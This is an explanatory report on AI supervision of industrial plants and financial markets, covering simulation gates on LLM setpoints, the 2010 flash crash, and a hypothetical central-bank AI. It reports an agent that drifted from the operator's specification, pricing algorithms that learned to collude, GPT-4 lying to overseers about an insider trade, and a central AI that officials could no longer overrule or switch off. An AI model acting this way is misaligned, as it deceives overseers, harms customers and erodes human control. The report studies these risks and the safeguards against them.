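The language model sets targets and never operates the valves directly. In the fourth arrangement, its targets also have to pass the gate, which copies the current state of the simulated column and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. The gate checks the result against nine limits, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid held at each end of the column, and what the flows and equipment can physically do. If the copy breaks any limit, the gate substitutes the last targets it accepted and logs how far the proposal was from each limit. The gate contains no learned component, so an engineer can reproduce every decision it makes.

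### Where the agent helped and where it did harm

The agent without the gate did better than MPC when the column started away from its target, but much worse when the column was already on target and the feed changed. Both tests covered 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition away from normal conditions. The scores below are 95th percentiles, so they reflect performance in the bad runs.

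| Test | MPC alone | Agent over MPC | Agent's score divided by MPC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target from elsewhere | 162.1 | 58.6 | 0.36 |
| Holding the target when the feed changes | 0.38 | 3.90 | about 10 |

The 95% confidence interval for the disadvantage in the second test extends to a factor of 16. Rosenthal attributes the split between the tests to how well the linear model fits the column. Far from normal conditions the model no longer fits, so a supervisor that picks new targets can help. Near a known operating point it fits well, so the supervisor has little room to improve control and many ways to disrupt it.

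The favourable result is weaker than the ratio suggests. A score of 58.6 is still very bad. Even spread over five one-hour scenarios, it means an average error of about 0.2, when each product should contain only 0.01 of the wrong component. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs in this test failed to finish, so the score may partly reflect which runs did. Engineers can also give MPC a nonlinear model, or switch its settings as conditions change, and Rosenthal tested neither. The agent beat a controller working outside the conditions it suited, which doesn't show that a plant needs a language model there.

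A second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than MPC when the feed changed, though only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. It completed only 33 of its 800 target-reaching runs, too few to confirm the favourable result.

At the normal operating point, the agent made good controllers worse in most scenarios. After a 20% rise in feed, adding the agent raised the error from 0.33 to 1.02 for PID and from 0.013 to 0.13 for MPC. When the feed contained more of the light component, the agent cut MPC's error from 0.012 to 0.004. With PID, it increased the error after every change in the feed, so a plant that replaced its MPC with this agent would do better to run its PID loops with fixed setpoints.

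Rosenthal advises leaving ordinary regulation to MPC and using the agent only when the linear model fits badly or the column has to reach a new state, with the gate checking every proposal. Nobody has tested that combination yet.

### What the gate stopped and what it let through

The agent's worst failure was to abandon the specification. In six of ten runs at one operating point, after the feed had risen by 20%, it treated the column's disturbed state as its new goal. As the bottom product became less pure, the agent loosened its target to match, which made the product even less pure, and the agent loosened the target again. In one case without the gate, the light component's share of the bottom product reached 69% instead of 1%.

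The gate limited this failure, cutting the median score at that operating point from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77, but it didn't prevent or reverse the drift. Each early proposal, taken alone, kept the column within all nine limits for the next 30 minutes, but the proposals were dangerous in sequence. By the time the gate blocked one, the last accepted target, which it used as the substitute, had also drifted and was already wrong. None of the runs Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour.

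The model drifted because its instruction to minimise the accumulated error left unclear that the error should be measured from the operator's specification. When Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, the drift disappeared in all ten runs and the median score fell to 0.13, a much better result than the gate achieved. However, somebody has to see a failure before they can write an instruction to prevent it, while the gate can limit failures that nobody has foreseen.

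Most of the gate's work had a less interesting cause. It blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, and 534 of those blocks happened because the top target of 0.99 was exactly equal to the upper limit on purity. MPC often settled slightly above its target, by between 0.00004 and 0.0006, and that was enough to break the limit. Of the 590 blocks:

- 318 replaced a target that was off specification with the specification itself.
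- 221 changed nothing, because the gate blocked the specification and then substituted it.
- 51 ended the run, because there was no earlier target to fall back on.

All 50 gated runs at one low-feed operating point ended this way before the agent had made any mistake. Its first proposal was the specification itself. A plant could probably avoid most of these blocks by setting the target slightly inside the limit, though Rosenthal did not test this.

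The gate also had an advantage it wouldn't have in a real plant. The plant was a simulation, so the gate could use an exact copy of it, and only future changes in the feed could make the forecast wrong. A simulation of a real plant leaves things out, and in a column this strongly coupled, a small error could make the gate pass bad targets or block good ones.

### Language models inside the loops

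In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) put the language models a level lower. Each control loop gets its own agent, whose instructions cover only that loop's controlled variable, setpoint and priority. When the agents' requests conflict, a "selector" chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as taking the highest or the lowest, instead of having the agents negotiate.

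Suppose one agent in a barn controls temperature and requests a fan speed of 40%, while another controls air quality and requests 60%. A selector that takes the maximum runs the fans at 60%. Engineers might also give a minimum temperature priority over both requests, so that the fans slow down when the barn is too cold. The same inputs always produce the same fan speed, however persuasive either agent's explanation is.

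The supervisor in this arrangement is very simple. It makes no plans, so it can be tested in full before it runs. Rosenthal's design gives the supervisor more freedom, so it needs a simulation to check the supervisor's choices. The selector guarantees which request wins but doesn't check whether that request is sensible. If the air-quality agent sends a mistaken request for 100%, a maximum selector will run the fans at full speed unless a higher-priority rule overrides it.

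Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design on dairy barn ventilation, in a four-day scenario with mixed seasons. The agents used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on one consumer graphics card. They made a decision every five minutes and gave a reason for each, which an operator could keep in a logbook. The researchers also tried a version in which a Claude model worked as a slower orchestrator above the agents. One barn is a modest test, and ventilation is a much easier problem than Column A, but the experiment shows that agents this small can run locally, without sending plant data to a cloud service.

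### Recovering from faults and analysing grids

A supervisor can also help when something breaks. Engineers write recovery procedures for the faults they expect, but operators have to work out how to respond to other faults from alarms, diagrams and manuals. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, give part of that work to a team of language-model agents. When the plant's monitoring detects a fault, the agents look up the affected equipment in a database of how the parts connect, then propose a new operating mode or new setpoints. Fixed rules and a simulation check the proposal. If the proposal fails, the agents receive the reason and try again. If time runs out, a conventional safety procedure takes over.

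The researchers tested this in simulation on a module that mixes batches of liquid and a stirred-tank reactor under PID control. With two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the agents found valid recoveries quickly enough for both processes. Evidence from real equipment is more limited. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), an earlier study by Vyas and Mercangöz, used only slow, simple laboratory systems without the coupled units of an industrial plant.

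The *Tutorial* by the same group also says when language models shouldn't be used for recovery. A rule table is enough if engineers can list the faults in advance, and a language model is too slow if the plant has to react within milliseconds. The models are most useful when a fault is unfamiliar and there is time to analyse it.

In power grids, the clearest recent result is an agent for analysis, described in *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026). The agent calls simulation programs in the right order to carry out studies that utilities need but are short of engineers to do, such as working out how many more solar panels a local network can take. The main danger is a silent mistake. If the agent runs the solver without first updating the network data, the solver reports success on the wrong network. A fixed program therefore checks before each call whether the earlier steps are complete.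 If they aren't, it blocks the call and returns a correction.

The system succeeded on 98.0% of 150 unseen queries with GPT-5.5 and 92.7% with the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, between 6 and 50 percentage points better than rival systems. These are good results for an agent that controls no switches or generators, but three wrong answers in 150 would matter far more if it did.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) applies a similar design closer to operations, in the control room of a transmission grid. Its orchestrator can call only approved tools, within a limited number of steps, and keeps a record for audit. It supports the operators, who make the decisions. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for a mine's operations centre that answers dispatchers' questions by calling specialised analytic agents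 and lists the calls it made for each answer.

### Supervision within one plant

None of these systems has been shown to coordinate several plants, let alone plants in different sectors. Google's came closest because it ran in several data centres, but it solved the same cooling problem in each, and Gamble and Gao describe no coordination between them. The other tests covered one column, one barn, two pieces of process equipment and a set of grid studies. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) applied language models to production systems more broadly, but through case studies and prototypes, and found that people were still needed in safety-critical conditions.

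Rosenthal suggests that the distillation design could transfer to chip making, pharmaceuticals, batteries and water treatment, because it needs only a simulation, a list of limits and a way to change setpoints. Each plant would then have its own supervisor built to the same design. A further supervisor above these would face questions that this research hasn't studied. According to *The CASE Framework* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI agents in companies, the control-theory work on language models covers one agent's loop at a time and doesn't explain what happens when controlled agents interact.

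Storage is one reason why plants may need less joint supervision than the parts of a single plant. If a refinery fills a tank and a chemical works draws from it, an hour's trouble at the refinery lowers the level in the tank but does not affect the chemical works. Their managers can agree quantities by the day or week in a contract. Two plants on the same steam main have no such storage between them, so a supervisor over both could be worthwhile, though this would be an argument for supervising only the steam.

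### What an operator can check in a setpoint

A supervisor that can only change setpoints is fairly easy to monitor. Rosenthal's agent sends two numbers and a short explanation every five minutes. An engineer can limit the numbers, replay the decision and see what changed. Checks are harder to write when the model controls equipment directly. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a language model commands five dampers, a valve and a fan in a building's air system, and their effects interact. Software can keep each command in range, but this doesn't guarantee comfort, fresh air, stability or low energy use.

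Even a setpoint within its limits can be wrong. The *Tutorial* by Vyas and colleagues gives the example of a temperature that looks reasonable but the plant can't reach, because its cooling is already at full power. Only a simulation, or an operator who knows the state of the cooling system, can reveal this. It might be better to process less material, but a controller designed only to hold a temperature won't make that change.

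Other targets are reachable but unwanted. Rosenthal's gate allows the bottom product to contain up to 3% of the light component, but the specification is 1%, so a target of 2.9% passes with nearly three times the specified impurity. An alarm based on distance from the specification would detect the drift sooner than the gate did, but it would also go off whenever the agent had a good reason to set a temporary target while returning the plant to normal.

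In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the agent's 12 proposals in every run. An operator who received a warning every five minutes, often about a block that changed nothing, would soon stop reading the warnings and could miss an important one.

An operator's surprise isn't a reliable sign of a mistake either. Google's operators were amazed when their system used winter weather to make colder water than usual, which saved energy. An operator who sees an unusual setpoint has to find out what it is meant to achieve before deciding whether to overrule it.

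The *Tutorial* recommends logging every proposal, the information behind it, the result of the checks and the outcome. It also recommends keeping the language model at a fixed version and replaying recorded faults before each update, since a new version may behave differently in the same situation. These logs help an engineer find a mistake afterwards if the engineer reviews the instructions in the prompt as well as the numbers. In Rosenthal's drifting runs, the early targets were all within limits, and the mistake was in the prompt.

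## Financial markets: separate trading systems and the proposal for a central-bank AI

Rival firms run thousands of trading systems in the same markets, and any large order can move the price that all the others respond to, often within a fraction of a second. These markets have nothing like the storage tank that can keep one plant's problems from reaching another. No supervisor directs the systems. They coordinate through prices, as the bakery's ovens could, but no price-setter adds up the demand, and the price is whatever the latest buyer and seller agreed on.

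This usually keeps buying and selling roughly in balance. It broke down in the United States for about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, although the programs involved were far simpler than today's AI.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading. Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

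At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It gave the job to an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time the sale took. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* set out what happened next:

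1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold anything for long, absorbed the first nine minutes of selling.
2. Over the next three minutes they sold aggressively to get rid of what they had bought.
3. Their sales raised the trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster.
4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one short burst they traded 27,000 contracts, 49% of the volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

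The fund's algorithm mistakenly treated trading volume as a sign of demand. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the one-minute volume reaches 40,000, the algorithm sells 3,600, although no new buyer wants to keep them. Unlike the bakery's ovens, the algorithm ignored the price, and its own sales helped raise the volume it was following.

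By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), all investors cutting their holdings sold more than 80,000 in that time, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The fund therefore accounted for less than half of this selling, which supports Chilton's view that there was "no one culprit".

The trouble spread to the share market through arbitrage, in which traders profit from price gaps between related markets. When the E-Mini became cheaper than the shares in its index, traders could buy the contract and sell the shares. Offers to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from the same shares' prices shortly before, but the main indices closed only about 3% down.

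### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini contract for five seconds to prevent a cascade of falling prices. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. According to preliminary figures from SEC and CFTC (2010), the E-Mini was down 9.18% at its lowest point, 5.12% at 3:00 and 3.48% at 4:00.

The fund's algorithm kept selling after the pause, more than twice as fast as before, and had sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by 2:51. The price rose anyway because there were now enough buyers to absorb the sales, so the size of the sale can't by itself explain the crash.

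The pause interrupted the trading that was inflating the volume and gave people and programs a few seconds to decide whether the price was a bargain. The exchange didn't need to know what the contract was worth, who was selling or why, and it didn't tell anyone to buy. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, which describes a more recent version of the rule, explains that customers can enter, change and cancel orders while trading is stopped, so that the market can find a proper price again. Such a pause is the weakest form of supervision, a veto that lasts only seconds. The traders remain separate systems and make all the decisions about what to buy and sell.

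It is less certain how much of the recovery the pause caused. Prices had fallen far enough to attract buyers, who might have arrived anyway. CME Group points out that the futures stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no such rule, kept falling steeply. That comparison is useful, but CME Group designed the rule, and the two markets differed in other ways.

The pause also shows a weakness, because it covered only one of several coupled markets. A supervisor over all the exchanges could have paused trading on all of them at once, but so could a shared rule under which a pause on one exchange triggers a pause on the others. The rule would be easier to test, and applying it wouldn't require working out what the traders were trying to do.

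### When similar models sell together

A trading pause gives buyers time to arrive, so it helps only if somebody wants to buy. Usually somebody does, because traders disagree. *Herding*, in which many traders make the same trade at once, removes this protection.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, notes that a market can produce sensible prices from fairly naive traders as long as their mistakes are independent. Suppose 100 funds each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly selling on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten sell on a typical day, and more than 20 sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If all 100 use the same model, they all sell on about one day in ten and none sell on the other days. The average is ten sellers a day in both cases, so it would not reveal this common-cause failure.

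Traders can also herd without sharing a model, because each has reason to fear what the others will do. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada reduce a bank's options in a crisis to "run or stay". Suppose several banks hold the same bond, and bad news has pushed its price from 100 to 95. A bank that sells at once gets 95. If it waits and the others wait too, the price returns to 100. If the others sell first, it gets 60. When the chance of the others selling is *p*, waiting is worth 100 − 40*p* on average, which is less than 95 if *p* exceeds 12.5%. A bank that thinks the chance is higher than that will therefore sell, even though every bank would be better off if they all stayed.

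Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to strengthen both kinds of herding. The banks' systems will learn from similar data, share the goal of profit and often come from the same few suppliers. They will also act faster, so a crisis that once took weeks could be over in hours or minutes. When the systems stay in the market, though, they will buy what others are selling and end small panics early. Overall, markets would be calmer on most days but have worse crashes on a few.

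This is a forecast based on economic reasoning. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that AI has not yet caused any notable crisis. They cite simpler programs as precedents, blaming them for the crash of October 1987, when markets fell 23% in a day, and for losses among computer-driven funds in 2007. Competition works against herding, since a firm whose model differs from the others can profit by buying when they sell. But that firm needs enough money to survive until prices recover, and in a panic its lenders may not wait that long.

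### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Separate systems can also coordinate when they should compete. In experiments, pricing algorithms that started with no knowledge of one another have learned to charge more than the competitive price, without exchanging messages.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two identical firms that repeatedly set prices while their costs and customers' response to prices stayed fixed. Each firm used a reinforcement-learning algorithm that received only the market prices and the firm's own profit. The algorithms could settle on collusive prices within 50,000 rounds and sustained them by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts.

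Suppose each firm earns 10 a round at the competitive price and 15 when both charge a high one. A firm that undercuts its rival for one round earns 20, a gain of 5. If the rival punishes it with two rounds of competitive prices, the firm earns 10 instead of 15 in each, so it loses 10 and ends up 5 worse off. Once both algorithms have learned this, neither has a reason to cut its price.

The punishments were strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of Frick's simulations. Training over 50,000 rounds would take five weeks for a firm that changed its price every minute, but 137 years for one that changed it daily, unless it trained the algorithm in a simulator first. Real markets also have more than two firms, and their costs and customers change. The experiment shows that collusion can arise without any instruction to collude, but not how common it is.

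*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports work by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which simulated investors with private information learned to trade on it less aggressively than they would have under competition. This moved the price less and let them keep more of the profit, but it left other traders with less informative prices. Some held back under the threat of punishment, as in Frick's experiment. Others held back because they shared a learning bias that made them too cautious. This "artificial stupidity" persisted even in efficient markets, where the threats didn't work. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a related result by Cont and Xiong (2024). Their simulated market makers, dealers who earn the gap between their buying and selling prices, learned to keep that gap above the competitive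 level.

Drexler hoped that clients could use rival AI services to check one another. That protection is weaker if the rivals have learned not to compete with each other. A supervisor over both firms would not solve this, because it could set the high price directly if it aimed for their joint profit. Customers need an outside authority that can test the algorithms against each other and see how each responds when the other cuts its price. One firm's records wouldn't be enough, since they would contain no agreement between the firms.

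### The Bank of England's simulations

The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, has begun to study these risks. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, discussed them in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms so far used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She warned that agents that respond in similar ways to the same trigger could make a market fall further, especially if their objectives drift from those their owners gave them.

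She argued that the authorities now have to ask whether they can see and contain what firms' models do together, as well as whether each firm manages its own models well. Three hundred well-run trading systems could each pass inspection and still all sell at the same moment.

The Bank of England already runs exercises in which financial firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn what the others would do, and answer again. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, describes Project Logos, a similar exercise with AI that it is working on with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation that serves central banks. Researchers observe agents built from language models as they manage portfolios in a simulated market, to learn which design features make an agent follow what other agents do. They could, for example, give all the agents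 the same model, then give them different ones, and compare how far prices fall.

The report gives no results from Project Logos. A simulation like this can show that a design can cause herding, but real firms may write different instructions, keep them secret and change them when they lose money.

Breeden also raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. These would extend the CME's five-second pause in trading to many more traders. She also raised the possibility of building public goals into the agents' objectives. This would need no central component, but a firm whose agent held back during a market panic for the public good would lose money to firms whose agents didn't.

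She also suggests a "digital twin" of the financial system, a model the central bank could use to simulate how firms affect one another. CHECO, the simulator in Chile's Project Cybersyn, had a similar purpose. The twin could become part of a supervisor if the central bank connected it to an AI that acts on its forecasts, but it is not a supervisor if officials only use it for information.

### BoB, an imagined central-bank AI

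VoxEU's column *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* describes a hypothetical central-bank AI called BoB, the "Bank of England Bot". The column belongs to the same line of research as Danielsson and Uthemann's papers. It describes how a central bank might end up with such an AI by handing over one task after another because the machine is cheaper and does well.

How well AI performs depends on the task. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) compares financial authorities' tasks by several criteria, five of which appear below.

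| Task | Data | Do the rules change? | Objectives | Who decides | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Hardly | Clear | One authority | Small |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Mostly one authority | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Completely | Complex | Several | Severe |
| Global financial crisis | Very rare or none | Completely | Complex and conflicting | Several, in many countries | Very severe |

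BoB would probably outperform people at the tasks in the top row. It would have many past cases to learn from, the rules would stay the same while it applied them, and an official could correct a mistake. It could also translate the rulebook into logical form and search it for gaps and contradictions, or compare the costs of different ways to close a small bank. In a crisis, when officials may have only hours, it could collect and analyse the facts while they decided what to do. The VoxEU column predicts that a bot supervising individual firms will be highly successful on 999 days out of 1,000.

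The argument for a central AI is that it could monitor the whole financial system, while each bank sees only its own position. Before 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, the complex bundles of loans central to that crisis. Different firms and authorities held the data, some of it in forms that nobody could legally combine. A central AI with legal access to all of it could detect that 20 banks were relying on the same buyer, which no single bank could see alone. BoB would therefore have an advantage even over a very good AI inside each bank.

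### Crises with no precedent

The same AI would be least reliable at the bottom of the table. A typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Fifty years of records from all 38 members would therefore contain about 44 crisis years, many of them from the same few international crises, whereas an image-recognition program can train on millions of photographs.

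Crises also differ from one another. They share causes such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safety, but authorities guard against the last crisis, so the next tends to start somewhere else. Regulators learned only after the 2008 crisis which data they should have collected on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to risky borrowers. BoB could also train on simulated crises, but these would include only what their designers had thought of.

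The central-bank AI could instead raise an alarm about anything unusual. Suppose it checks 1,000 possible weaknesses every trading day and raises a false alarm for 1% of them. Officials would get ten false alarms a day, or 2,500 a year. They would wait decades for an alarm that mattered, and would soon stop reading them.

Better data wouldn't settle what BoB should aim for. An objective such as "prevent the failure of important banks" leaves open whether taxpayers, shareholders or foreign depositors should bear the loss. In the worst crises ministers take over, and they may change the law within days, as Switzerland did when Credit Suisse collapsed. Some of the best solutions were new at the time, such as the Swedish central bank's decision in 1992 to divide banks in two to separate bad loans from good ones, a method that others have used since.

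The VoxEU column illustrates the danger of fixed objectives with EURISKO, a program that beat human players at a naval war game in the 1980s. It sank its own slowest ships, which made the rest of its fleet faster. A human admiral doesn't need a rule against this. The column argues that a central bank couldn't list every such rule in advance, and that BoB, unlike people, can't revise its objectives in a crisis.

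This part of the argument is weaker now, because a modern language model can account for the rule that admirals shouldn't sink their own ships, and officials can give it new instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT gave Danielsson and Uthemann a sensible answer to the question, though they pointed out that its training data probably covered EURISKO. The difficulty about who should bear the loss is more lasting. A model might predict exactly what ministers would choose, but it has no right to choose for them, and during a crisis they may not have decided yet.

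### Firms that learn what BoB watches

Banks change their behaviour when an authority starts to measure them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. Suppose BoB limits how much banks can borrow to buy shares. A bank at the limit can sign a derivatives contract that pays it the gains and charges it the losses on £100 million of shares. It takes the same risk as if it had borrowed to buy the shares, but has no loan for BoB to detect. Some of the banks that failed in 2008 had reported unusually high levels of capital, which is supposed to absorb losses.

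Private firms could use their own AI to find such gaps faster. Their task is also easier, since a firm needs to find only one gap while BoB has to watch them all. A firm could work out what BoB reacts to by repeatedly observing its decisions. BoB could act partly at random to prevent this, but regulated firms are entitled to consistent treatment, and with enough observations they could also estimate the probabilities behind its choices.

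BoB would also face a harder problem than collecting the scattered knowledge Hayek described, because some of the information it needs doesn't exist yet. Nobody at a bank knows how it will respond, under future managers, to a kind of panic nobody has imagined.

A single central AI could encourage herding. If BoB favours one method of measuring risk, banks will adopt it, see the same dangers at the same time and sell the same assets. If BoB and the banks also buy their models from the same supplier, BoB may miss a bank's bad decision because it would have made the same one. A mistake by one of many human supervisors usually affects a few firms, while a mistake by BoB could affect all of them. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different models from the firms they regulate and consult several suppliers on important questions, which would give the authority itself some of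 the benefits of separate systems.

### Links, automatic loans and an AI that intervenes

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) nevertheless argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that the authorities should use much more AI. Most of their proposals do not require a supervisor over the trading systems.

The simplest option is for authorities to record which models each important bank uses, who supplied them and what data trained them. If eight of the ten largest banks manage their cash with the same model, the authorities can then spot a possible common-cause failure before it happens. They would need reports from the banks but no power over individual trades.

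*Federated learning* would help authorities that can't share confidential data. Each would train a neural network on its own computers and share only the network's parameters, which a common network would combine. This method has proved useful against fraud and money laundering. It is a better way to link separate authorities, though relying on the combined network alone could cause them all to miss the same problems.

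The most ambitious links would connect an authority's AI directly to those of the banks:

1. The authority's AI describes a situation, such as a 10% fall in the price of government bonds, and asks each bank's AI what it would do.
2. It adds up the answers and estimates how far prices would fall if all the banks did what they said.
3. It sends this result back to the banks' systems, which revise their answers.
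4. It repeats the process with different responses by the central bank, such as lending to everyone or only to the weakest.

A central-bank AI would address a real weakness of separate systems, since no bank alone can work out the combined effect of all the banks' decisions. The banks would keep their models and data secret and continue to make their own decisions. The authority's AI would be a central component, but it would ask questions rather than give orders.

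The banks' AI systems might not answer honestly. Banks already tell governments that disaster will follow unless they get help, and their AI systems could learn to do the same. The systems might also lie without being told to. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues (2023), researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and lied about the trade to its overseers. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest asking several banks the same question, and asking each bank in different ways. This would catch a clumsy lie better than one that all the banks had reason to tell.

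A less obvious danger is that the third step could set off a run. Danielsson and Uthemann argue elsewhere that runs start more easily when firms are surer of what the others will do, and the authority would make them surer by telling each bank's AI that most others would sell. In a calm month the banks could use this warning to prepare, but during a panic they could respond by selling. The links therefore seem much better suited to rehearsals than to live use.

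Another proposal is a *triggered facility*, in which the central bank promises to lend automatically when some measure crosses a published threshold. Suppose it promises to provide cash at 90 for the shared bond in the example. A bank that waits while others run now gets 90 instead of 60, so waiting is worth 100 − 10*p*. Selling at 95 is better only if *p*, the chance of a run, is above 50%, compared with 12.5% without the promise. If the promise is credible, the run may never start and the central bank may never have to pay.

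A fixed rule can do this without a central AI. It acts as fast as the trading systems do, and anyone can read it in advance. However, banks may take more risk if they expect a rescue, and the central bank will lose money if the bond is worth only 60. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit these risks by asking for good collateral and lending less than it is worth. People would have to set the thresholds, and firms would study them as closely as anything else the authorities publish.

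Only the last proposal, a "strategic" facility, amounts to BoB. An AI trained on data from many authorities would look for weaknesses, test possible interventions through the links and carry out the best one, automatically or while a person watches. It would act on the market by lending, and would decide when, to whom and how much, but even this AI wouldn't tell any trading system what to buy.

The argument for a central-bank AI is speed. In the past, officials or leading bankers could persuade banks to act together, as J. P. Morgan did in New York in 1907. A bank's AI may sell everything before anyone can reach the bank. If the banks' systems predict a slow response from the central bank, they are more likely to pull out early, so waiting for a person's approval could itself raise the risk of a crisis.

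But a fixed trigger is just as fast. The strategic AI would improve on the fixed rules only in crises they don't fit, which are the unusual ones for which it has the least data. Danielsson and Uthemann call this "wrong-way risk" and accept that AI is least reliable when the decisions matter most. Their analysis therefore supports the links and the automatic loans more than it supports the AI that intervenes.

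### Switching off a trader, a market or BoB

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a kill switch would work for most AI systems in finance. Shutting down one firm's AI could leave its trades half finished, and that AI's purchases might have been holding up the price. Breeden's guardrails, like the CME's five-second pause, would apply to everyone in a market at once, so a trader who couldn't sell would know that nobody else could sell in that market either.

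BoB would be harder to stop than a market. A central bank might at first use it only for advice. After several years of good advice, the bank would have fewer staff who could do the analysis themselves. In a fast crisis, BoB might then offer officials one plan that looked sensible and another that looked disastrous. Officials would still formally make the decision, but they would have no practical way to reject BoB's recommendation. Turning BoB off could by then be more dangerous than leaving it on, and the VoxEU column concludes that a bot in charge of the system's stability needs a kill switch "but probably will not get one".

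The central bank could prevent some of this by keeping BoB out of any service that must run every day and by regularly rehearsing a crisis without it. Both precautions cost money in quiet years, when BoB would be performing well and the staff who could replace it would look unnecessary.

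## Language-model orchestrators tested against single agents and teams of equals

Researchers can easily compare these arrangements on office work by giving the same hundred questions to one language model, a team of equals and a team under an orchestrator, then counting the right answers. A central bank can't start a financial crisis to compare a supervisory AI with separate systems.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025, since revised), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

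### One research task, from question to answer

Suppose an analyst asks how a planned merger would affect a retailer's profit. In the central design that Kim and colleagues tested, an orchestrator and three workers would handle the question as follows:

1. The orchestrator splits the question into parts, such as news and regulation, the company's official filings, and the effect on its shops and warehouses.
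2. It writes instructions for each worker.
3. Each worker takes up to three steps, such as searching the web or opening a filing, and adds what it finds to its own history.
4. The workers report to the orchestrator. They can't contact each other.
5. The orchestrator compares the reports and either sends out new instructions or stops. It can run up to five rounds.
6. It combines the reports into one answer.

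A single agent would make its searches one after another and keep everything it read in one history, at least until the history grew too long for the model. In the team, each worker's history stays with that worker, and only a short message goes to the orchestrator. Information can therefore get lost when the orchestrator writes the instructions and again when the worker writes its report. Kim and colleagues call this loss the "coordination tax".

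For example, the retailer's accounting year might end in January. One worker reports costs for the accounting year, and another reports sales for the calendar year. Both reports are accurate, but the orchestrator subtracts the costs from the sales and gets a profit figure that doesn't correspond to either year. A single agent with both documents in its history would have a better chance of noticing the mismatch.

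According to *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026), Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, objects that multi-agent designs are fragile because context and unstated decisions end up scattered among the agents. One such decision is which of two kinds of year to use. Hayek described a similar problem for economic planners, but an analyst can avoid it by using one agent.

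An orchestrator can also prevent omissions because it checks the reports against each other. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use something they had already established. The rate was between 16% and 25% at baseline and 8.3% under central coordination.

### Five structures on six kinds of task

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, three agents work on the task without communicating, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A *central* team has an orchestrator and three workers. In a team of *equals*, three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also exchange some messages directly.

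Kim and colleagues tried these structures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the tools and task prompts the same, and ran each combination on 50 to 100 tasks on four of the benchmarks but only 20 on the two software benchmarks, which cost more to run. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and each team's change relative to it.

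| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
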